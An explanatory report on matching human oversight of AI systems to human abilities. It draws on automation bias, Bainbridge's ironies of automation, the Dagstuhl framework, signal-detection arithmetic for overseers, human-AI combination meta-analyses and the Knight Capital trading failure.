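# Matching human oversight of AI to what people can do, and covering the remaining risks with other safeguards

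## What overseers are asked to do, and what people do well and badly

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. For example, when a patient arrives at a hospital after a fall, an AI tool marks regions on a head CT scan that may be bleeding and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist then looks at the scan and makes the diagnosis. If the tool has missed a bleed, the hospital expects the radiologist to find it. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether radiologists can do that late in a shift, after a long run of correct results from the tool.

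Lawmakers often write rules as if people could oversee AI effectively. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Psychologists and engineers have studied people who supervise machines since the mid-twentieth century, first in air traffic control, power stations and cockpits, and their findings are much less encouraging.

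### The parts of an oversight task

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) discuss the brain scan case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and stress that oversight has to be deliberate, which means an organisation must name the people who will do it, train them and give them time. The overseer may be the system's user, such as the radiologist at the screen, or someone else, such as a senior colleague who audits diagnoses afterwards. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Having a radiologist sign every report meets that standard only if patients fare better than they would without the signature.

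Overseers work on different timescales. In real-time oversight, a person checks individual outputs as they occur, as the radiologist does. In systemic oversight, a person watches the system's behaviour over many outputs, for example when a clinical safety officer tracks whether the tool's accuracy is drifting. In compliance oversight, a person enforces rules on the organisation that runs the system. Most legal and public discussion and most psychological research concern real-time oversight.

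Real-time oversight takes four steps. The overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, decide to act, and act before the harm occurs. The radiologist must see the faint bleed that the tool did not mark, tell it apart from a harmless irregularity, overrule the tool, and alert the surgical team while treatment can still help. Failure at any step lets the error through. Suppose an overseer succeeds nine times in ten at each step, given success at the earlier ones. The overseer would then complete all four steps in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, of cases, so about a third of the errors would get through even though the overseer is good at each step.

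The decision to act depends on the organisation as much as on the overseer. An operator may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to dispute it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so it could not have stopped the grades from going out even if its members had correctly identified a problem.

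### Dividing work by comparative ability

An obvious way to divide work between people and machines is to give people the tasks they do better and machines the rest. The American psychologist Paul Fitts gave this idea its standard form in 1951, in a list of eleven statements for air traffic control planners. According to the list, people are better at detection, perception, improvisation, and reasoning from particular cases to general rules, while machines are faster, more powerful, and better at routine work and doing several things at once. Engineers later nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

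De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it survived sixty years of criticism because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better than a person and otherwise have little reason to. They also argue that an engineer cannot use rival theories of human-machine partnership to decide whether to automate a given function.

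The objection to the list is that automation changes the work left to people. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it. It draws on the human-factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who wrote that automation "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often ones that nobody anticipated. When a machine takes over reading scans, for example, the radiologist's new job is to watch a machine that is nearly always right. According to Fitts's own list, dull and repetitive work of this kind belongs to the machine. Fitts's group also urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic equipment and take over when it broke down, and suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead.

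Lists of comparative ability also go out of date. Fitts counted inductive reasoning as a human strength. On GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, experts with doctorates answer about 65 per cent correctly. The strongest baseline model scored 39 per cent when researchers released the benchmark in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026. Designers can still start from such a list, but predicting how well a person will perform in the job that automation has created requires studying the person and the machine together.

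### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the job that automation leaves to people. It discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where designers regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers also leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and often nobody has thought about how to support them.

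Once a machine runs a process, the operator still has to monitor it and take over when the machine fails. Taking over requires practised skill, but operators no longer get that practice. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the process swing back and forth around its target. An expert operator who has spent years only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and unusual actions are needed, so they need to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

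Operators who rarely control a process lose knowledge of it as well as manual skill, because people retrieve what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know its current state. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from an automatic system within seconds has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

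People cannot monitor a system attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that an organisation installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more exactly, then asks a person to confirm that it decides correctly. The person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge more generally whether the results seem acceptable. If the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the person has no sound basis for judging the results either, so Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

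Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work. She also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and the settings it discusses differ from many uses of AI. A radiologist or a benefits officer reviews separate cases, often with minutes to spare, and does not have to stabilise a reactor. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The irony about checking applies to AI almost unchanged, but the one about emergency takeover applies mainly where the system controls something that moves.

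### Four limits and how researchers measure them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Researchers measure it by mixing wrong suggestions among correct ones and comparing people's accuracy on the two sets. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI tool. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Older flight-simulator studies, which the World Economic Forum article cites, recorded error rates of around 55 per cent in scenarios where pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. Someone who works with a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will usually be right to agree with it, and every independent check takes time, so laziness is a poor explanation for these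 results. But the overseer is there to catch the one wrong output, and a habit of agreeing makes it easier to miss.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's detection of rare events during prolonged monitoring. Researchers measure it by having people watch a display for infrequent signals and tracking how the share they detect changes over time. Bainbridge drew on experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950 to conclude that even a highly motivated person can keep up effective visual attention to a nearly uneventful source for at most about half an hour. The finding applies better to someone supervising a self-driving car than to someone reviewing one case file after another, although a reviewer who almost never encounters an error faces a related difficulty.

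Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people no longer practice because a machine does the work. Researchers can measure it by testing people without the machine before and after a period of using it. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually becomes worse at noticing missing clauses. Better AI may speed up the loss because people hand over more of the work. This mechanism is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of lawyers to support it.

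A person needs time to perceive a problem, understand it and respond, and can follow only a few things at once. Researchers measure speed by timing the interval between an event and a correct response, and attention by adding tasks until performance drops. The designer then has to compare the response time with the time available before harm occurs. Some systems work far too quickly for anyone to supervise. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection.

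A remedy for one limit often leaves the others alone or makes them worse. An alarm relieves overseers of constant watching but does not preserve their skill. Regular practice without the machine, which pilots already get, preserves skill but does not let people keep up with a machine as fast as a fuel injector. Some designers propose artificially adding events to keep the overseer alert. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. She also reported a study in which a computer aid lowered overall performance because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

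### What people contribute

People often know things about a case that the system does not. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion. That is reasonable for most patients, but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A physician who has talked to the patient can correct the estimate. This advantage does not depend on the physician reasoning better than the software, so making the software smarter does not automatically remove it. The advantage shrinks when an organisation gives the system the same records and conversations, and it disappears if the overseer sees only what the system sees.

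People also contribute knowledge of norms. They absorb a community's rules, including unwritten ones, by living in it. They can recognise when applying a policy strictly would be unfair, and they can bend a rule for a good reason. But Crootof and colleagues note that people are also inconsistent, prejudiced, slow, easily tired and swayed by irrelevant events. One study they cite found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost.

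People can also handle situations that no designer foresaw. A driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. Crootof and colleagues described even the most advanced AI as failing after small changes in its task. That description no longer fits the leading systems, so the contrast with people is less sharp, but the human ability is still valuable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, argues that engineers wrongly treat variation in human performance as a defect to control. Procedures, training and automation all have gaps, and they work in practice because people adapt to fill those gaps.

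A case from Michigan suggests that human review can reduce an automated system's errors but still leave many of them. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, and for a time the system accused people and began to seize their wages and tax refunds with nobody involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these fully automatic findings to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those where a human reviewer took part. The audit was not an experiment, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, so review may not explain the whole difference.

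### Reasons for involving a person other than catching errors

Improving accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person can play. Policymakers usually have in mind corrective roles, which include fixing errors, tailoring a result to circumstances and countering bias. A person may also serve as a backup when the system breaks down, or help users deal with the system. Some roles exist mainly to preserve a job or to show that the authorities have done something. The other four are giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. Any of these four can justify a person's involvement even where accuracy does not improve.

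Someone who loses a job or receives a prison sentence needs an explanation to accept the decision or contest it. An overseer who provides that explanation needs to understand how the system reached its result, but does not need the power to change it. An overseer without that understanding can only make up an explanation afterwards. People also seem to care whether a human or a machine decides. In a study cited by Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the origin of the data mattered far more to them, which suggests that adding a person would do little to reduce distrust.

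The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that a machine that makes a grave decision about someone treats that person as an object, and that only a human decision-maker can show proper respect. Some European lawyers therefore treat human involvement as a fundamental right, while the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called such views "neo-Luddite". The weak form holds that a human decision-maker gives the affected person a chance to be heard and to supply missing context. An official who signs without listening satisfies neither form. The weak form is easier to defend, and a regulator can check whether it is met.

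Accountability requires someone who can answer for a decision. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to give a person this role when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final choice. These conditions correspond closely to the four links of the oversight chain, and a person who lacks them merely absorbs blame. In 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The type showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that many failures of AI oversight lie outside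 the overseer's control, and that the law should not make a scapegoat of whoever happened to be there.

Human slowness is useful when the aim of oversight is to slow a process down. For example, a rule that a person must approve every trade would reduce the advantage of firms that trade at machine speed. Because the rule is meant to make trading less efficient, it makes no sense to judge the overseer by the number of errors caught.

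Regulators need to state which role they intend the human overseer to play. Crootof and colleagues point out that professional groups tend to defend their jobs by saying they correct errors. A regulator who accepts that claim without testing it may overlook a better algorithm or keep a reviewer who adds mistakes.

### Safeguards that do not depend on noticing

Where people cannot correct an AI system's errors, alternative safeguards are needed. An alternative safeguard is a technical check, test or institutional control that does not depend on a person noticing an error in the moment.

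A technical check is an automatic mechanism that limits, blocks or flags what a system does while it runs. For example, Positive Train Control on American railways automatically stops trains to prevent accidents. A hard limit is a technical check that stops an action when it crosses a fixed threshold, such as a maximum flow rate on a pump that delivers drugs to a patient. Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The weakness of technical checks is that someone must define in advance what the system may not do. Manheim and Homewood note that this works for narrow systems in known conditions but fails when the context changes or the system's range of action has no clear bounds.

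Testing lets people look for errors when nobody is in a hurry. In red-teaming, for example, people try to make a system misbehave before its release so that the developer can fix the faults they find. Testing can expose a fault that would appear once in ten thousand cases, which no one reviewing single cases would recognise as a pattern. But testers will miss faults that appear only in situations they did not think to create.

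An institutional control is a rule or body that decides whether and how an organisation may use a system. Examples include prior approval, audits, legal review and the right to appeal an automated decision to a person. The person who hears an appeal has a far easier task than the radiologist on the night shift, because the complainant has already noticed the problem and the reviewer can study a single case without time pressure. But an appeal usually comes after the decision, and it helps only people who know they have something to appeal. Before taking money from the people it flagged, MIDAS sent them a questionnaire, but many of these went to mailboxes that nobody was checking, and the system proceeded when no reply came.

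## A procedure for comparing an oversight task with human abilities

Before an organisation relies on a human overseer, it should find out whether its people could do the job. It must describe the job in enough detail to check this, then estimate how many errors the overseer would catch and how many correct outputs they would reject.

### The Dagstuhl framework

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what effective oversight of AI requires. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that the seminar's main result was a general framework, and they stress that oversight depends on an organisation's other measures against risk. Gaube and colleagues published the framework in March 2026, with a template that organisations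 can fill in.

The framework has two layers. The task layer covers the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer covers the job of watching that work, including the overseers, their tools, and the time and rules they work under. In the head CT example, a radiologist belongs to the task layer when making a diagnosis and to the oversight layer when looking for the tool's mistakes. The template requires a separate description of each role, even when one person holds both.

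The procedure also describes real-time, systemic and compliance oversight separately, because each has its own loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In real-time oversight, a radiologist follows these steps to correct a bleed that an AI tool missed. In systemic oversight, a clinical safety officer notices that missed bleeds are becoming more common, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. The loops are connected, so a radiologist who keeps correcting the same fault can report it to someone who can fix it.

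Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for monitoring. The relevant information must be available to the overseer, who must detect it and interpret it correctly. Information is unavailable if it arrives late or is scattered across several systems. An overseer may miss it on a crowded screen, or see it but misinterpret it because of earlier experience with the system. Each failure needs a different fix, since training radiologists to read confidence scores won't help if the scores never appear on their screens.

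To intervene, an overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The intervention must also be feasible, meaning that it is available, addresses the risk and does not take too much time, money or effort. For example, a radiologist may have the authority to reject the tool's output, but if each rejection takes ten minutes of paperwork and the shift leaves too little time for that, rejection is not feasible as a routine safeguard.

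### What the four trial applications showed

Teams of the paper's co-authors tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT diagnosis. The hiring system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound can cause transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager who sees only the score cannot detect this, so the design includes a tool that warns of poor audio and high transcription error rates. Writing down everyone's role also revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

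In the insulin example, a pump adjusts the patient's insulin using readings from a glucose sensor, and the overseer is usually the patient. The patient can notice feeling shaky, knows about a recent meal, can check the sensor with a finger-prick test and can switch the automation off. But the pump also works while the patient sleeps, when oversight depends on an alarm waking someone. The alarm can fail if a battery runs down or the signal drops.

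The air traffic control team reported that infeasible oversight is almost unheard of in its field. Controllers are highly trained and check the software's predictions continuously as part of their ordinary work. Many organisations also keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft if the main system becomes unusable.

These trials, done on paper, showed that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but nobody measured whether overseers then caught more errors. The template's testers also came from the group that wrote it. Detailed answers required experts in the task, the technology and AI governance, whom a small organisation may not have. Gaube and colleagues do not say what an organisation should do when meaningful oversight is not achievable.

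### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The framework builds on Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button on a factory robot gives this power, but a broken stop button does not.
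- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the available interventions to choose a suitable one. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might have the power, knowledge and self-control to correct its errors, and use them to make its decisions worse.

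Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks any of them should not take the blame.

They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers. Training is the only one they expect to support all four conditions. Accountability may make overseers pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report after every override, they may let doubtful outputs through. Conflicting roles can also weaken an overseer's intentions. For example, a hiring manager whose job is to find the best candidates may resist correcting an unfair score if that means interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

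*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to interfaces and jobs. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, since that depends on the setting. A regulator can use them to identify which condition is missing, but not to predict how many errors an overseer will catch.

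### A regulator's checklist

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about the technology, how people interact with it and how overseers behave. A regulator can turn each assumption into a question for the organisation that wants to use a system.

| Mistaken assumption | Question for the organisation | Example from the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| The system will operate in the expected conditions | What happens when conditions change? | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
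| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | What triggers a handover, and has anyone tested it? | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect some serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Do overseers judge differently when they see the system's output? | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| Human supervision means the decision is not automated | When do overseers depart from the recommendation? | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
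| Overseers have authority to decide | Who has overruled the system, and what happened next? | Ofqual's external advisers could not change how it used its grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Does the combination beat the better of the two alone? | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Overseers have the means to override | Can they complete an override in the time available? | Polish employment advisers had excessive workloads, and some managers forbade overrides |
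| Explanations improve oversight | Do overseers catch more wrong outputs with explanations? | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Is the system good enough before anyone reviews its output? | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments that many doctors were poorly placed to challenge |
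| Overseers know what to do | What guidance tells them when to intervene? | Basque judges and police often lacked training in using a score for partner violence |
| Overseers are able to do the task | Can they take over at the moment the system fails? | The pilots of Air France Flight 447 could not respond effectively when automation failed in 2009 |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | What do their targets reward? | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for the volume of debt notices |

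The examples show that each assumption can be false, but not how often. The row on explanations needs particular care, because the EDPS also recommends explainable systems and cites research in which good explanations reduced overreliance. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that a given explanation helps overseers find wrong outputs.

Agreement rates are also easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That could mean the police were deferring to the system or that its recommendations were usually right. To tell which, an auditor needs to know what officers did when the system was wrong.

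### Monitoring as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, for whom the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. The theory separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones from the readiness to reject outputs. To measure both, a researcher needs the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects.

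Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and the overseer has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The overseer catches 12 wrong outputs and misses 8, and also rejects 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Of the overseer's 61 interventions, 12 are right, or about one in five.

This overseer agrees with the system 93.9 per cent of the time. Someone who rejected 61 outputs at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only about one error. A perfect overseer would agree 98 per cent of the time, and one who accepted every output would agree 100 per cent of the time, so a higher agreement rate can indicate either better oversight or no oversight at all.

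*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for a person checking AI-assisted work. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before objecting. The overseer in the example has a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.7.

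If a manager tells this overseer to be more suspicious, the criterion falls but the sensitivity stays the same. In the standard model, raising the hit rate to 80 per cent would also raise the false alarm rate to about 14.5 per cent. The overseer would catch 16 errors instead of 12, but would reject about 142 correct outputs instead of 49. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, the overseer needs better information, more skill or more time.

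An organisation can estimate these rates by planting test cases whose correct answers it knows. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff examine and tells them whether they found each one. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping overseers attentive, but it can also be used to measure their hit rate. The test should include correct outputs that look surprising, because if only caught errors counted, a person could score perfectly by flagging everything. Small tests also need a correction, which usually adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of planted errors. Someone who catches all five planted errors then has an estimated hit rate of 5.5 out of 6, or about 92 per cent, rather than 100 per cent.

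### How error rates and costs change the result

The share of interventions that are right depends heavily on how often the system errs. With the same overseer and 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of interventions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | about 1% |

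When the system becomes more accurate, fewer errors get past the overseer, but almost all of the overseer's objections are now mistaken. Colleagues may start ignoring the objections, and the overseer may stop making them.

The table assumes that the overseer's hit rate stays the same as errors become rarer, which is probably too optimistic. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of those images. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. The students were not experts and were not checking an AI system's work, so the figure may not apply to AI oversight. But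 earlier researchers found the same pattern in radiology and baggage screening.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the unlabelled images throughout. Among the test images, which gave people feedback, they made up 20 per cent for some participants and 50 per cent for others. Participants in the 50 per cent group missed fewer cancerous cells. An organisation that plants errors to measure its overseers' performance may therefore also improve their detection by planting more errors than would occur naturally, though it would then need to allow for the higher error rate when estimating their performance in ordinary work.

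Whether the overseer is worthwhile also depends on costs. Suppose each wrong output that gets through costs $1,000 and each wrongly rejected output costs $100. In the original example of 20 errors, having no overseer would cost $20,000. With the overseer, the eight missed errors cost $8,000 and the 49 mistaken rejections cost $4,900, for a total of $12,900. If the overseer's time costs $5 per output, the total rises to $17,900, which is still less than the cost of having no overseer.

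If a mistaken rejection costs $500 instead, the total before paying the reviewer is $32,500, and the organisation would do better without the overseer. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, oversight reduces costs in this example only if a missed error costs more than about four times as much as a mistaken rejection (49 ÷ 12). With one error per 1,000 outputs, a missed error would have to cost about 83 times as much.

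Costs should also determine how suspicious the overseer is. If a missed error costs $5,000 and a mistaken rejection costs $100, the mistakes of the suspicious overseer who catches 16 errors cost about $34,200 in total, compared with $44,900 for the one who catches 12. A hospital looking for brain bleeds may reasonably accept more false alarms than a bank reviewing small payments. Some harms are hard to price, and the people who bear them often don't set the threshold, so a regulator should ask who chose the figures.

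### Adding an automatic check

Now suppose the organisation adds an automatic check that catches 70 per cent of the errors, and that either the check or the overseer can block an output. Alone, the overseer would miss 8 of the 20 errors and the check would miss 6. If their misses are independent, the check catches 70 per cent of the 8 errors the overseer misses, leaving 2.4 on average.

If the overseer and the check never miss the same error, no errors remain. If they tend to miss the same ones, as many as 6 of the 20 remain. In that worst case, the overseer misses every error that gets past the check, and so prevents no additional harm while still rejecting 49 correct outputs.

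An overseer and an automated check can miss the same errors. A blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and an image-checking program, and an overseer who sees that the check has raised no warning may look less carefully. To measure this overlap, the organisation can plant errors and record which safeguards catch each one. It can reduce the overlap by giving the check a different source of information, or by having the overseer judge the case before seeing the check's result.

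Having a second person review critical decisions, as the EDPS recommends, raises the same problem. When Epping and colleagues combined the judgements of up to seven students by majority vote, the miss rate at 10 per cent prevalence rose with the size of the group. The typical student missed more than half of the cancerous cells, so the majority usually missed them too. If any one reviewer can reject an output, adding a reviewer cannot increase misses in this way, but it can increase false alarms.

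*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a different arrangement, in which a person and an automatic checker supply independent evidence for one joint decision. In that model, if the checker doubles the evidence available to the overseer in the example, the hit rate rises from 60 to about 85 per cent at the same false alarm rate. When the checker breaks down, the hit rate returns to 60 per cent, or falls lower if the overseer has lost skill. The organisation should therefore test the overseer with and without the checker.

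### What experiments on human-AI combinations found

The worked example shows how an overseer can make results worse, and experiments suggest that this happens often. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23.

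When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. People scored 55 per cent on the hotel reviews, and the combination scored 69 per cent. On the bird images, people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

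Those experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers made only small checks of the agents' work, and results varied widely between experiments, but the overall pattern matches the earlier one even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

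In most of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, too few to establish a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

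These experiments measured task performance, while oversight aims more narrowly to reduce harm. An overseer who slightly lowered average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevented one disaster. But the results count against giving a person the final say on every output by default, especially where the AI is better at the task.

### A decision sequence

To apply these findings, an organisation can ask four questions about each kind of error. Can a person see it? Can they see it in time? Can they see it often enough? Do they have the authority to act on it? If any answer is no, the organisation should not count that person as a safeguard against that error. It can change the arrangement and ask again, or use a different safeguard.

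**Can a person see the error?** The overseer needs enough information to tell a wrong output from a correct one, and the knowledge to interpret it. If the information exists but does not reach the overseer, the designer should change the display. If the error appears only as a pattern across many cases, the organisation needs statistical monitoring and someone with the power to act on the results. Sometimes nobody can judge an output by looking at it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the software's developers often do not understand. Such outputs need testing before use or, where possible, a formal proof that they behave as intended.

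**Can the person act in time?** If harm would occur before a person could respond, the system needs a hard limit or must hold the action until someone has reviewed it. If engineers cannot define suitable limits in advance, the organisation should narrow the system's use until they can.

**Can the person catch the error often enough?** The organisation has to decide how many errors it can tolerate, then test its overseers under working conditions. If it can accept 3 wrong outputs in 1,000, the overseer in the example, who lets 8 through, does not meet the target. Adding the automatic check would meet it if the check's misses were independent of the overseer's, but not if the check missed all the same errors, so the organisation has to measure the overlap before relying on both together. It could also improve the AI system or use the person more selectively. Sterz and colleagues describe a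 method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The system goes ahead if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Researchers have found that restricting people's choices in this way improves accuracy on some tasks.

**Does the person have the authority to act?** Overseers need permission to overrule the system, a working means of doing so and no reason to fear the consequences. Their organisation should supply whatever is missing. If it will not, the safeguard has to come from outside the chain of command, through prior approval by a regulator, an independent audit or an appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. More training would not have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade them to override the system.

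The answers can change with the circumstances. A patient with an insulin pump may pass all four tests at lunch but fail the time test while asleep. During sleep, the pump needs automatic dose limits, and an alarm can add protection only if someone will reliably wake and respond.

For some errors, the overseer fails a test and no other safeguard can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In that case, the organisation should not use the system for that task. Gaube and colleagues do not say what to do in this situation, but the EDPS warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a defective system.

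## Automated stock trading: automatic limits where people are too slow

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made trades that nobody had asked for while staff tried to work out what was wrong. They took about 45 minutes to stop it, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The program was ordinary software rather than AI in the current sense, but AI trading systems also act much faster than a person can understand what they are doing.

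### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. According to the order, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. SMARS was supposed to stop when the smaller orders added up to the original.

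The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check. On that server the flag still switched on Power Peg, which now had no working counter to stop it.

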